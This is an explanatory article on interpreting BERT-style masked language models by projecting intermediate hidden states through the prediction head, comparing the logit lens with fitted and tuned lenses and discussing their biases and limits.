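# Reading a Masked Language Model's Hidden States as Words

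## How does a masked language model fill a blank, and how can a hidden state be read as words?

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing words in a text from the words on both sides of them. The best-known is BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018. Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation gives the example "Plants create [MASK] through a process known as photosynthesis". The model returns a probability for every entry in a fixed vocabulary as a candidate for the blank. Others have since applied the same training to document search, to proteins and, in masked diffusion language models, to writing whole texts. Masked diffusion models start from blanks and fill them over many steps.

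A masked language model represents each piece of its input as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of stages. The model's final step turns only the last version into probabilities for words. But a researcher can send an earlier version through the same step and get a ranked list of words for a stage at which the model itself makes no prediction. Researchers use these lists to find out where in the network a prediction forms, or what information is in a vector that was never meant to predict words. Most of this work on BERT dates from 2019 to 2023. How far the lists can be trusted depends on what the final step does and which vectors it was trained to handle.

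### Tokens, layers and hidden states

BERT works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). Common words have their own token. A rarer word such as "flightless" is split into two tokens, "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. Pieces like "##less" also appear in readouts, where they can be mistaken for noise.

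For each token, the model looks up a vector called an embedding, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and 1,024 in the larger. It adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence and a third that marks which of two text segments the token belongs to. The sum is the input to the first layer. The smaller version has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, and the larger has 24 layers and about 340 million.

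Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over all positions and adds up vectors from them in proportion to those weights. The feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds the output of each step to that step's input, giving x + f(x). This addition is called a residual connection. After each addition, BERT applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, divides by their spread, and applies a scale and shift learned in training.

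A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer. Counting the input sum, the smaller BERT produces 13 vectors per position, or 130 for a ten-token sentence. To fill a blank, the model normally computes its prediction from only the final vector at that position.

### Training on blanks

In BERT, each position can attend to the positions on both sides of it, whereas in a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. This means BERT can't be trained on the usual task of predicting the next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Masked Language Models* that the task becomes trivial when attention can reach the answer in the input. Training therefore has to remove the answer from the input, as in the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise that Wilson Taylor proposed in 1953 for measuring how readable a text is.

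Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of token positions at random and trained the model to give the original token at each of them. They did not blank out every chosen token. Suppose the sentence is "my dog is hairy" and the choice falls on "hairy":

- In 80% of cases the model receives "my dog is [MASK]".
- In 10% it receives a random token instead, as in "my dog is apple".
- In the remaining 10% it receives "my dog is hairy" unchanged, and still has to output "hairy".

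Training uses the mixture because ordinary text contains no [MASK] symbol. A model trained only on [MASK] might build poor vectors for real words in later use. With the mixture, the input doesn't indicate which visible tokens are genuine or which the network will have to predict, so the network has to keep a context-dependent vector for all of them.

The error at each chosen position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the original token. About 150 of every 1,000 tokens are chosen, of which about 120 are masked, 15 are replaced with random tokens, and 15 are left unchanged. The other 850 supply context but add nothing to the error.

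The mixture matters more when the model is not retrained for the task. When Devlin and colleagues used [MASK] for all chosen tokens and then retrained the whole model on a sentence-inference task, accuracy was 84.3%, against 84.2% with the mixture. When they froze BERT and used its vectors to find names in text, the all-[MASK] version scored 94.0 and the mixture 94.9. Reading hidden states as words is closer to the second case, because it also leaves the vectors unchanged. Even there the difference is small, and *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* (Meng, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023) cites later work in which training on [MASK] alone did well.

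The more important consequence for readouts is that BERT learned to turn vectors into words mainly at masked positions, which accounted for four-fifths of the word predictions it was trained on. A readout at a visible position uses the same operation, but BERT was trained much less on it at those positions.

The first vector at a masked position is the embedding of [MASK] plus the position and segment vectors, which are the same whatever the rest of the sentence is about. Any words read from this vector therefore come only from the position and the model's fixed weights. Everything specific to the missing word has to arrive through attention. Meng and colleagues saw signs of this in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, where the number of dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variation among [MASK] states increased through the layers.

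### From the last hidden state to a word

The part of the model that converts a hidden state into a score for every token is the prediction head. Many descriptions reduce it to one multiplication, and Jurafsky and Martin's textbook does so too. BERT's actual head has more parts. In the code that Hugging Face publishes, it carries out these operations in order:

1. A dense layer multiplies the hidden state by a square matrix and adds a constant vector. The output has the same length as the input.
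2. An activation function, GELU, bends each number separately. It multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Large positive numbers pass almost unchanged (2 becomes about 1.95), while large negative ones shrink nearly to zero (−2 becomes about −0.05).
3. Layer normalisation brings the result to a standard average and spread, then applies its own learned scale and shift.
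4. The head takes the product of this vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which yields one number per token.
5. It adds one bias per token, a constant that does not depend on the input.

The results, one for each token in the vocabulary, are the logits, the tokens' raw scores. A last function, softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. In one line:

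p = softmax(E·LN(GELU(W·h + b)) + c)

Here h is the last layer's hidden state at the blank, W and b are the matrix and constant of the dense layer, LN is layer normalisation, E is the table of token embeddings with one row per token, and c holds the biases. p lists a probability for each token.

The table E is the same one the model uses at the input, so the vector that represents "Paris" when the word enters the network is also used to score "Paris" at the output. A token's score is high when the transformed state points in the direction of the token's embedding, and a longer embedding amplifies the effect. Because the table is shared, the head needs few additional parameters. In the smaller BERT, whose released version has 30,522 tokens, the table contains about 23.4 million numbers, and the head adds only about 620,000, most of them in W.

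For example, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, gave the 24-layer BERT the sentence "aldridge had shoulder surgery in [MASK]". The head's five highest-ranked tokens were september, november, december, august and july, which all fit because the sentence doesn't specify the month.

### Giving the head an earlier state

Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, define the head as a function that takes a vector and returns a distribution over the vocabulary. Nothing in that definition requires the vector to come from the last layer. To read layer l, one puts that layer's hidden state where the last one stood and leaves everything else alone:

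pₗ = softmax(E·LN(GELU(W·hₗ + b)) + c)

This operation is called vocabulary projection, and the ranking it produces is called the readout. A raw projection feeds a state from an earlier layer into the head unchanged. A fitted projection first passes the state through a learned map that converts it into last-layer form. At the last layer, the raw projection equals the model's own prediction by definition, but at earlier layers, its agreement with that prediction has to be measured. A well-formed readout doesn't show that the projection worked, because the head turns any 768 numbers, even random ones, into a ranking with probabilities that add up to 1.

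Current software supports the procedure. Hugging Face's library can return the hidden states of all layers, and the *bert_mlm_head* component of TransformerLens, a toolkit for inspecting transformers, turns BERT vectors into logits.

The raw projection became widely known as the logit lens through work on a different model, GPT-2. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, which applied GPT-2's output step to the states of its intermediate layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Readouts from the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top already, and the later layers mostly reordered the leading candidates.

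One test passage was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", the top continuation in an earlier layer was "oreceptor", for "autoreceptor", and "oregressive" replaced it in later layers. After "175", the readout changed from "million" to a comma, although the actual text had "billion". The readouts converge on the model's final output even when that output is wrong, so a confident readout from a late layer isn't evidence that the answer is right.

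In another of the blogger's examples, a text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers. The word had been in the input all along, so the network must have carried it in some form that the readout at the predicting position did not show. The blogger warns that the lens extracts part of the information in the states and that other parts may not be visible as scores over tokens.

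The post uses a thought experiment to show that the trick need not work. A network could perform the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates its vectors in some arbitrary way. No information would be lost and the output would be the same, but the intermediate readouts would be gibberish because the directions would no longer match those of the embeddings. Two features of real transformers make this less likely. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave a vector roughly unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one big one. These features are reasons to expect the layers to share a coordinate system, but they don't guarantee it.

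### What differs in BERT

Applying the method to BERT changes it in two ways, and the nonlinear step in the head causes more trouble. In GPT-2, the logits are a linear function of the last hidden state, apart from a final layer normalisation. A researcher can therefore split that state into the pieces that different layers added and calculate approximately how much each piece contributes to the logits. In BERT, these contributions do not add up to the logits, because the head applies GELU, and GELU of a sum generally differs from the sum of GELU applied to each part. For example, GELU(1) + GELU(−1) is about 0.68, but GELU(1 − 1) is 0.

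The dense layer before GELU adds another difficulty, because training fitted its weights W only to last-layer states. GPT-2 compares the state with the token embeddings more or less directly, but BERT applies a learned transformation first, so even its last-layer state need not resemble the embedding of the word it predicts. The argument from residual connections is also weaker for BERT, which normalises after every addition. Each layer therefore rescales the earlier state twice as well as adding terms to it.

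These are reasons for caution, and some evidence supports it. Yom Din and colleagues found that raw projections from BERT's first ten layers hardly ever matched the final output.

The other difference is which token the readout predicts. A left-to-right model such as GPT-2 has to turn the state at each position from a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next one, so an intermediate readout can contain traces of both. BERT's readout predicts the token at the same position. At a masked position the input is always the same symbol, as Yom Din and colleagues note, so the readout is easier to interpret because there is no input word to confuse with the prediction.

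If the input shows "hairy" at a visible position and the readout there is also "hairy", the network may simply have kept the token it received. Training even rewarded this copying when a token was chosen for prediction but left unchanged. The readout could count as a prediction from context only if [MASK] replaced "hairy" in the input.

### A toy example

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens and vectors of two numbers. It omits the dense layer, GELU, layer normalisation and the biases, so a token's logit is the dot product of its embedding and the hidden state. For the sentence "The capital of France is [MASK]", the hidden state at the blank is (0.5, 1) after a middle layer and (2, 0.5) after the last layer. "Paris" has the embedding (2, 0), so its logit at the middle layer is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 1.

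| Token | Embedding | Middle logit | Middle probability | Last logit | Last probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.19 | 4 | 0.79 |
| London | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.31 | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| the | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.04 |

(Rounding takes the probabilities slightly above 1 in total.)

We can safely conclude that if the network had stopped at the middle layer and applied its head there, its output would have been "the". Measured by the head's logits, the later layers moved the state towards "Paris". They changed the state by (1.5, −0.5), which raised the logit of "Paris" by 3 and that of "London" by 1, and lowered that of "the" by 1.

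The middle ranking plays no part in the model's computation. The next layer receives the vector (0.5, 1) and may use it in ways unrelated to the three scores. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the model first chose "the" and then switched to another answer.

The embedding of "London" lies exactly halfway between the other two, so its logit is always the average of theirs. It therefore comes second for every possible hidden state, barring ties, and its rank doesn't show that the sentence made another capital more likely. Embeddings in a real vocabulary are arranged much less rigidly, but the logits of tokens with similar embeddings still tend to rise and fall together, so some words appear in a readout because their embeddings are close to those of other high-scoring words.

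The readout also discards information. A state of (3, 3.5) gives logits of 6, 6.5 and 7. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and these are the same as for the state (0.5, 1), so the two states give identical probabilities. A later layer could still produce quite different outputs from them.

The rotation from nostalgebraist's thought experiment distorts the readout more. Rotating the last-layer state (2, 0.5) by a quarter circle gives (−0.5, 2). The logits become −1 for "Paris", 1.5 for "London" and 4 for "the", so the readout gives "the" a probability of 0.92. The rotated state still contains everything needed for the right answer, and a later layer that reverses the rotation restores "Paris" to 0.79. An answer missing from a raw projection may therefore be fully present in the hidden state, in a form the head cannot use. A fitted projection is meant to correct this kind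 of mismatch, but because it is learned, part of its output may come from the projection itself rather than from the hidden state.

Even if "Paris" had come first at the middle layer, that would show only that the head can extract "Paris" from the state, not that the later layers rely on it. For this reason, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, classes vocabulary projection as correlational and notes that the output does not necessarily depend on a component with a high projection score. Testing for dependence requires an intervention, in which researchers alter the middle state and see whether the final prediction changes.

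## At which layer does the prediction become readable?

In 2023, Yom Din and colleagues measured how often the readout at each layer of the 24-layer BERT agrees with the model's final prediction. They drew random sentences from Wikipedia, 9,000 for fitting and 3,000 for validation. In each sentence they replaced one randomly chosen token with [MASK] and recorded the hidden state at that position after every layer. They then read the states with a raw projection and with a fitted projection whose learned map is a single matrix.

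### A matrix from each layer to the last

For each layer l, the fitting step looks for the matrix Aₗ that minimises

Σ ‖Aₗ·hₗ − h₂₄‖²

The sum runs over the training sentences, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Ordinary least-squares regression finds the matrix that best maps the state after layer l to the same blank's state after layer 24. The matrix has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or about a million numbers, and is the same for every sentence.

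The matrix is applied to each position's vector separately, so it can't take information directly from other words in the sentence. If "surgery" influences the fitted readout at layer 4, attention must have carried some information about surgery to the blank by that layer.

Yom Din and colleagues scored the readouts in two ways. Precision@k is the share of sentences in which the readout's top token is among the k tokens the final layer ranks highest. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the final layer gives to the readout's top token, so lower is better. In the toy model of the previous section, the middle layer's top token was "the", which the final layer ranked last of three with a probability of 0.04. Precision@1 and Precision@2 are both 0, and surprisal is −ln 0.04, or about 3.2. A readout with "Paris" on top would have had a surprisal of about 0.24. Neither score depends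 on the word Wikipedia had in the blank, so a readout scores well even if it matches a wrong final answer.

### What the two readouts found in BERT

The raw projection's Precision@k was close to zero in the first ten layers, even at k = 10, while the fitted projection's was between 8% and 52%, depending on the layer and k. From layer 3 onwards, more than a quarter of the model's final predictions were readable with the fitted projection. At most layers, its Precision@1 was more than 17 percentage points above that of the raw projection, which started to work only in roughly the second half of the network.

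The low end of the 8% to 52% range may not mean much, because a fitted map can occasionally be right even before any attention, by mapping the input vector at a blank to a common token such as "the" or a comma.

For the sentence "aldridge had shoulder surgery in [MASK]", these were the five highest-ranked tokens:

| Layer 4, raw | Layer 4, fitted | Layer 12, raw | Layer 12, fitted | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
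| fellowship | time | cyclist | 2009 | september |
| employment | it | emergencies | 2008 | november |
| agreement | her | seniors | 2010 | december |
| ##ostal | them | cycling | 2006 | august |
| ##com | work | pennsylvania | 2007 | july |

With depth, the fitted readout goes from words that can follow "in" to years and then to months, which looks like a prediction getting more specific. By layer 12, the blank's state clearly encodes that a date belongs there. Precision@1 and Precision@5 still count the layer-12 readout as a failure because "2009" is not among the final top five predictions, so a sensible readout can score low.

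Some of the apparent noise in the raw readouts repeats across sentences. In another of the team's examples, the reader is asked to do something before they "continue reading", and the raw readout at layer 4 also contains "fellowship" and "##com". At layer 12, "seniors" appears for both sentences. The sentences have nothing in common that would explain these words, so the words probably reflect the head more than either sentence.

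The researchers also checked plausibility by hand, judging which of the top five tokens from each state would be grammatical in the sentence. They used 50 news sentences and the 25 states at each blank (the input sum and the outputs of 24 layers). They found 85.4% of the fitted map's tokens grammatical, compared with 52.8% of the raw projection's. The raw projection produced more plausible tokens than the fitted map in fewer than 4.3% of the 1,250 cases. The 52.8% doesn't conflict with the near-zero precision in early layers because it is an average over all depths, including layer 24, where the two methods are identical. Grammatical fit is also an easy test, since many nouns can follow "surgery in".

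The fitted maps did not depend much on the kind of text. When the team fitted them on Wikipedia and tested them on news, or the reverse, BERT's average Precision@1 changed by about one percentage point or less. GPT-2's average dropped by 5.5% in one direction and 8% in the other. The fitted projection had the same advantage in the 12-layer BERT.

The prediction is readable at layer 3 for about a quarter of blanks, but in a different experiment from the same study, the rest became readable much later. Yom Din and colleagues stopped the computation once the readout's top token was far enough ahead of the runner-up, and adjusted the threshold until the readout matched the final prediction 95% of the time. On average, BERT could skip about 4.8 of its 24 layers with the fitted map and about 3.5 with the raw projection. Reaching that reliability therefore takes about 19 layers with the fitted map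 and 20 or 21 with the raw projection. The methods differ greatly in the early layers, but by this measure they are little more than one layer apart.

### Why the raw projection fails

Part of the explanation is probably where BERT puts its normalisation. Many later transformers, and GPT-2 before them, normalise the input of each attention step or feed-forward network and then add the output to an untouched copy of the state:

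h_next = h + f(LN(h))

BERT adds first and normalises the sum:

h_next = LN(h + f(h))

Researchers call these arrangements pre-LN and post-LN. In a pre-LN model, the last hidden state is exactly the state after layer l plus everything that later layers add to it. A raw projection of layer l leaves out those additions. If they are small, or mostly strengthen what is already there, the readout will resemble the final prediction.

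BERT normalises its hidden state twice in every layer, so that state is not a plain sum of the layers' outputs. Between layer 4 and layer 24 there are 40 normalisations, and *BERT Busters* (2021) explains that each one has its own learned scales and shifts. One layer may enlarge a coordinate that the next layer shrinks, and nothing in the architecture forces a given direction to mean the same thing in every layer.

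Normalising after the addition also makes older content fade. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) points out that this normalisation bounds the length of the hidden state, whereas in a pre-LN model the length can grow without limit. Suppose that every update is as long as the current state and at right angles to it. The sum is then √2 times as long, and normalising it back to the original length shrinks the old content to 71% of its former size. After five layers, which contain ten additions, about 3% is left. In a pre-LN model with ten updates, each as long as the original state, the old content would keep its full size and the total would be about 3.3 times as long. Real updates are not this regular, but the arithmetic shows why an early BERT state can be a poor approximation of the last one even if no layer specifically removes old content.

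The measurements fit this account. Yom Din and colleagues tested how well one layer's unchanged state approximates a later layer's state. In BERT, this approximation failed completely between most pairs of layers, and fitted matrices improved on it by more than they did in GPT-2. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies a post-LN transformer that plays chess, also had to extend the logit lens before using it on that architecture.

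Normalisation order can't be the whole explanation, though, because raw projection also fails on pre-LN models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that when raw projection was applied to BLOOM and OPT-125M, two left-to-right language models, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, another left-to-right model, the readouts made no sense before layer 21, even with a version of the method that keeps the model's last layer in place.

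"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" identifies two problems that can arise in any transformer when the output head is applied directly to an intermediate hidden state. First, later layers may add roughly the same vector whatever the text is. Skipping those layers leaves that vector out, so the head receives inputs unlike any it received in training. Second, the directions along which hidden states vary change with depth. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two coordinates with such large values that they account for most of the variation. Even without those two coordinates, the directions differ more the farther apart two layers are.

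It is hard to say how much of BERT's failure comes from post-LN, because BERT and GPT-2 also differ in their training task, and BERT's head has the extra dense layer and GELU step. Separating these causes would require comparing two encoders that differ only in the order of normalisation.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' own remedy, the tuned lens, is also a fitted projection. It applies an affine map to the hidden state, meaning a matrix followed by the addition of a constant vector, and then uses the model's own output step:

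qₗ = head(Aₗ·hₗ + bₗ)

The constant bₗ makes up for what later layers add on average, and the matrix Aₗ corrects for the drift in directions. Each layer has its own pair, which the researchers call a translator. Training changes only the translators, while the model and its head stay frozen. For a model the size of BERT-large, each translator would have about a million parameters, whereas a new output table would have more than 31 million per layer.

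Least squares asks the map to reproduce the last layer's vector. The tuned lens asks it to reproduce the last layer's probabilities. Its training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the final distribution p and the readout q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v)·log(p(v)/q(v))

with the sum running over all tokens v. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows when q gives little probability to tokens that p favours. For the toy model's middle and last layers it is about 0.93, using natural logarithms.

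The two objectives can give very different losses for the same map. In the toy model, the states (0.5, 1) and (3, 3.5) lead to identical probabilities, so a map that produces one instead of the other has a KL divergence of zero but a squared error of 12.5. Least squares penalizes differences that don't affect the head's output, and coordinates with very large values account for most of that penalty. A small error along a direction that separates two nearly tied tokens can also change which token ranks first while adding little to the squared error. The KL objective is better suited to determining when a prediction becomes readable, while least squares is more informative about how similar the layers' vectors are.

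Least squares takes much less computation than training a tuned lens. Yom Din and colleagues needed one state from each of 9,000 sentences, while the standard tuned-lens recipe runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65 million in all. Tuned-lens training still takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors. The two teams worked at the same time, and each left a direct comparison of the methods to future work.

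On the left-to-right models that Belrose and colleagues tested, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the raw projection did, with less bias towards particular tokens. A translator trained for one layer of Pythia 12B also worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss of prediction quality. The loss was smaller where the layers' states varied along similar directions (a rank correlation of −0.78 between loss and similarity), as expected if the translators correct for drift. But these results don't cover BERT's post-LN architecture. Belrose and colleagues designed the method mainly for pre-LN models and left out OPT-350M because it is post-LN.

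The layer at which a prediction becomes readable can depend heavily on the choice of lens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "the best of times" to "worst". With the raw projection, the relevant components were readable only in layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, the same components in the same model were readable from layer 3, six layers earlier. A feed-forward unit in layer 3 already promotes "worst", and a unit in layer 5 reads as "opposite".

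Fitting a map doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) tested language models that receive images as a series of vectors, and measured how many of those vectors had an interpretable readout. The tuned lens did worse than the raw projection in three of four combinations of language model and image encoder, and gained only 1.8 percentage points in the fourth. In one combination, it improved the early layers but lost 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output at a position, which is useful only if that output describes the position's contents well. The output may not do so at an image position, but it does at BERT's masked positions because BERT was trained to fill them.

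### Can the fitted map get ahead of the model?

A fitted map is trained on thousands of examples of how the model's computation ends, so it may carry out a step that the model has not yet done. If so, whether a prediction is readable at layer 3 would depend as much on the map as on the layer.

Belrose and colleagues reply that the map is trained to match the model's own output. A probe trained on correct answers can score better by picking up facts the model hasn't learned or doesn't use, whereas a map trained on the model's predictions gains nothing from such facts and has to reproduce the model's mistakes too. The same reply applies to Yom Din and colleagues' matrices, which are trained on BERT's own last-layer states. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), by contrast, the test sequences came from processes with known probabilities, so the researchers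 could train a tuned lens on the true next-token distribution. They warn that a lens trained this way may reveal mechanisms that the model does not use, and they used shuffled and random targets as controls.

I find the reply convincing against one version of the objection and not against the other.

Training a linear map to match the model's final predictions keeps it from adding facts that the model doesn't encode anywhere, but the map can still add facts that the model only retrieves in later layers. Suppose the state at a blank contains "France" and "capital" after layer 6, and the model doesn't retrieve "Paris" until layer 15. A linear map can do the retrieval itself. Let "France" add 2 to the scores of "Paris" and "French", and let "capital" add 2 to the scores of "Paris" and "Berlin". "Paris" then scores 4, while "French" and "Berlin" score 2 each. Training favors this shortcut because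 it brings the readout closer to the final prediction, so "Paris" would appear in the layer-6 readout, nine layers too early.

Researchers have reported this behaviour in left-to-right models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes tuned-lens readouts that "skip to the answer" in early layers and miss the intermediate concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, says one of the tuned lens's main limitations is that its learned maps may hide intermediate steps and produce readouts that resemble the final output.

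The workspace study uses a different map, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how the last hidden state responds to small changes in that layer's hidden state, and averages these responses over 1,000 texts. The resulting matrix replaces the remaining layers, as in a fitted projection, but it is computed from the model's own responses rather than trained to predict the output. In roughly the first third of the network, its readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. A tuned lens tends to make the early layers look more readable, but the Jacobian lens may show more accurately what the model has worked out so far.

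Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to four left-to-right models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the top-ranked readouts, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Around 80% of the tokens ranked first at that layer no longer ranked first at the last layer. The researchers conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses and refines them. The raw projection instead ranked mostly rare tokens first.

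The frequent tokens may have a less interesting explanation. If a state contains no useful information, the readout with the lowest KL divergence is the average of all final distributions, and common words head that list. The map's constant can produce this average whatever the state is. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the training objective was responsible by cutting the weight of "the" in it by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers, which counts against the weighting of frequent words as the cause. A more direct check would be to give the map an average state instead of the real one. If "the" still came first, the readout would contain no information about the particular text.

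By layer 3, BERT's hidden state at a blank often contains enough information to predict the model's eventual choice with a single matrix. We can't tell from the precision scores whether BERT itself has put that information together by then.

### Protein models and newer encoders

*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the BERT study, and examines 26 protein models from seven families. One family, ESM-2, consists of masked language models with 8 million to 15 billion parameters, whose tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The team trained tuned lenses on 435,458 protein sequences, using only masked positions for the masked models, and read the layers on 40 other sequences. They report the KL divergence from the final distribution and the top-1 overlap, which is the same as Precision@1.

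In ESM-2, the KL divergence falls slowly towards the later layers, most clearly in models with 150 million parameters or more. Top-1 overlap rises towards the end. Looking across all the families, Siji and colleagues conclude that the top prediction often settles well before the last layer, and that later layers mainly adjust the probabilities around it. The larger ESM-2 models fit that summary less well, because their overlap rises most in the final layers, which means the favoured amino acid still changes late for a fair number of blanks.

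A high overlap is also easier to reach here than in BERT, because there are only about 20 amino acids. A random guess matches the final choice about 5% of the time, compared with about 0.003% for BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The KL curves are more informative than the overlap because they reflect changes in all 20 probabilities.

The team used a test that doesn't rely on any readout to check whether late layers make small adjustments. They skipped one layer's update at some positions and measured the effect on masked positions they had left alone. In the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on later computation, which is consistent with small adjustments.

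Their third measurement is harder to interpret. They fed each layer's output to the standard head, with no fitted map, to predict the effects of mutations in 217 laboratory data sets. The first half of ESM-2's layers improved the predictions very little. In models with at least 650 million parameters, performance was strong by the middle layers and then improved more slowly. The small improvement in the first half could mean that those layers contribute little to the task, or only that the head can't decode their output yet, as in BERT.

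In ESM3, by contrast, which takes in a protein's three-dimensional structure as well as its sequence, mutation predictions hardly improved over the first 60% of layers. In those layers, the hidden states for a protein's sequence closely resembled those for its structure, but they diverged afterwards. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert both inputs into a common form before most of the prediction work begins. The relative depth at which predictions become readable in one model is therefore a poor guide to the depth in another, even when both models learned by filling in blanks.

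For text, no newer figures have clearly replaced those from 2023. No study of this kind seems to have been published on ModernBERT, an encoder released in December 2024, or on similar recent models. ModernBERT normalises before each sublayer, so the raw projection might work better on it than on BERT. The failures on BLOOM and OPT-125M are a good reason to test this before relying on it.

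## How much of the readout comes from the head and not from the hidden state?

A readout depends on the head as well as on the hidden state. The head contains constants that raise the scores of some tokens regardless of the state. It was trained mostly on masked positions, and it can only rank tokens in its own vocabulary. So a readout can include words that don't reflect anything in the state, and it can omit information that the state contains.

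### Constants that favour common words

One of these constants comes from the head's layer normalisation. Let x̂ be the vector once this step has standardised its average and spread, and let γ and β be the learned scale and shift. The step's output is γ ⊙ x̂ + β, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. Multiplying by the embedding table E and adding the token biases c gives

logits = E·(γ ⊙ x̂) + E·β + c

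Only the first term depends on the hidden state. The rest, E·β + c, is a fixed number for each token, the same for every sentence, position and layer. GPT-2 has no token biases, but its final normalisation still adds E·β. A short web note, *LogitLens without bias (GPT2)*, separates out this constant and argues for omitting it when studying what an intermediate state represents.

In the three-word toy model, a hidden state of (0.1, 0.1) gives "Paris", "London" and "the" a logit of 0.2 each, so it doesn't favour any of them. A bias of 1.5 on "the" raises its logit to 1.7 and its probability to 0.69. Anyone who saw only the readout would think that the state encodes "the". The same bias distorts the readout much less when the state is informative. For the last-layer state (2, 0.5), "Paris" still comes first, though the bias lowers its probability from 0.79 to 0.69.

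In real models the constants favour common words. Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that the bias terms in the heads of BERT and GPT-2 contribute significantly to the models' ability to reflect how often words occur in a corpus. *LogitLens without bias (GPT2)* reports, from their work, that the constant E·β in GPT-2 encodes word frequency in the training corpus.

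Kobayashi and colleagues compare the effect to logit adjustment, a technique for classifiers whose training data contain some classes far more often than others. It corrects each class's score by the logarithm of the class's frequency. If the head's constant were exactly the logarithm of a word's frequency, the logits would split like this:

log p(word | context) = log p(word) + log [p(word | context) / p(word)]

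The last term measures how much the context changes the word's probability, and it would be the hidden state's contribution. If "the" makes up one word in 20 and another word makes up one in 20,000, the constant puts "the" ahead by ln 1,000, or about 6.9 logits. Weak evidence for the rarer word won't bring it near the top.

### When to remove the constant

Removing the constant makes sense for studying what information a particular state holds about its text, because the constant contains none. It gives the wrong answer for what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In the toy model, a state of (1, 0.5) gives "Paris" a logit of 2, "London" 1.5 and "the" 1 before the bias is added, so "Paris" leads with a probability of 0.51. Adding the bias raises the logit of "the" to 2.5, and the model would output "the", with a probability of 0.51. Scores that compare a readout with the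 final prediction, such as Precision@k, therefore need the head intact.

A researcher can avoid the choice by comparing two states, subtracting the logits of one readout from the logits of another. E·β + c is the same in both, so it cancels exactly, and the difference depends only on the two states.

BERT's head also has a bias that cannot be subtracted from the final scores. The dense layer adds the constant b before GELU, so the effect of b depends on the hidden state. Even a hidden state of all zeros produces a ranking, because W·0 + b = b, and layer normalisation then rescales GELU(b) to the standard spread. The words at the top of that ranking come entirely from the head. They are quick to look up, and they should count for little when they appear in other readouts.

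Some of the preference for common words is in the hidden state itself, so removing the head's constant leaves it in place. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examines dimensions of the last hidden state that take extreme values for most inputs. Pythia-12B, a left-to-right model, has 36 such dimensions out of 5,120. When the researchers set all the others to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts and used only 195 different tokens. When they set only the 36 to zero, the number of different tokens rose from 7,504 to 11,116, and accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3%. Five of the eight models they tested behaved this way.

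BERT may be different. Puccetti and colleagues observed in 2022 that BERT tended to predict *more* common words after they removed its extreme dimensions, as Macocco and colleagues note. The two studies used different kinds of model and different criteria for "extreme", so it isn't clear which difference matters.

### Bias from reading an early layer

The raw projection adds its own bias. Belrose and colleagues averaged the raw readouts at each layer and the model's final predictions over a data set, then computed the KL divergence between the two averages. A lens could be wrong about every sentence and still score zero, as long as its errors didn't favour particular tokens. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence was 4 to 5 bits, which means the average readout gave the tokens that the model normally predicts too little probability, by a factor of about 16 to 32 (a geometric mean).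 By comparison, the average outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits.

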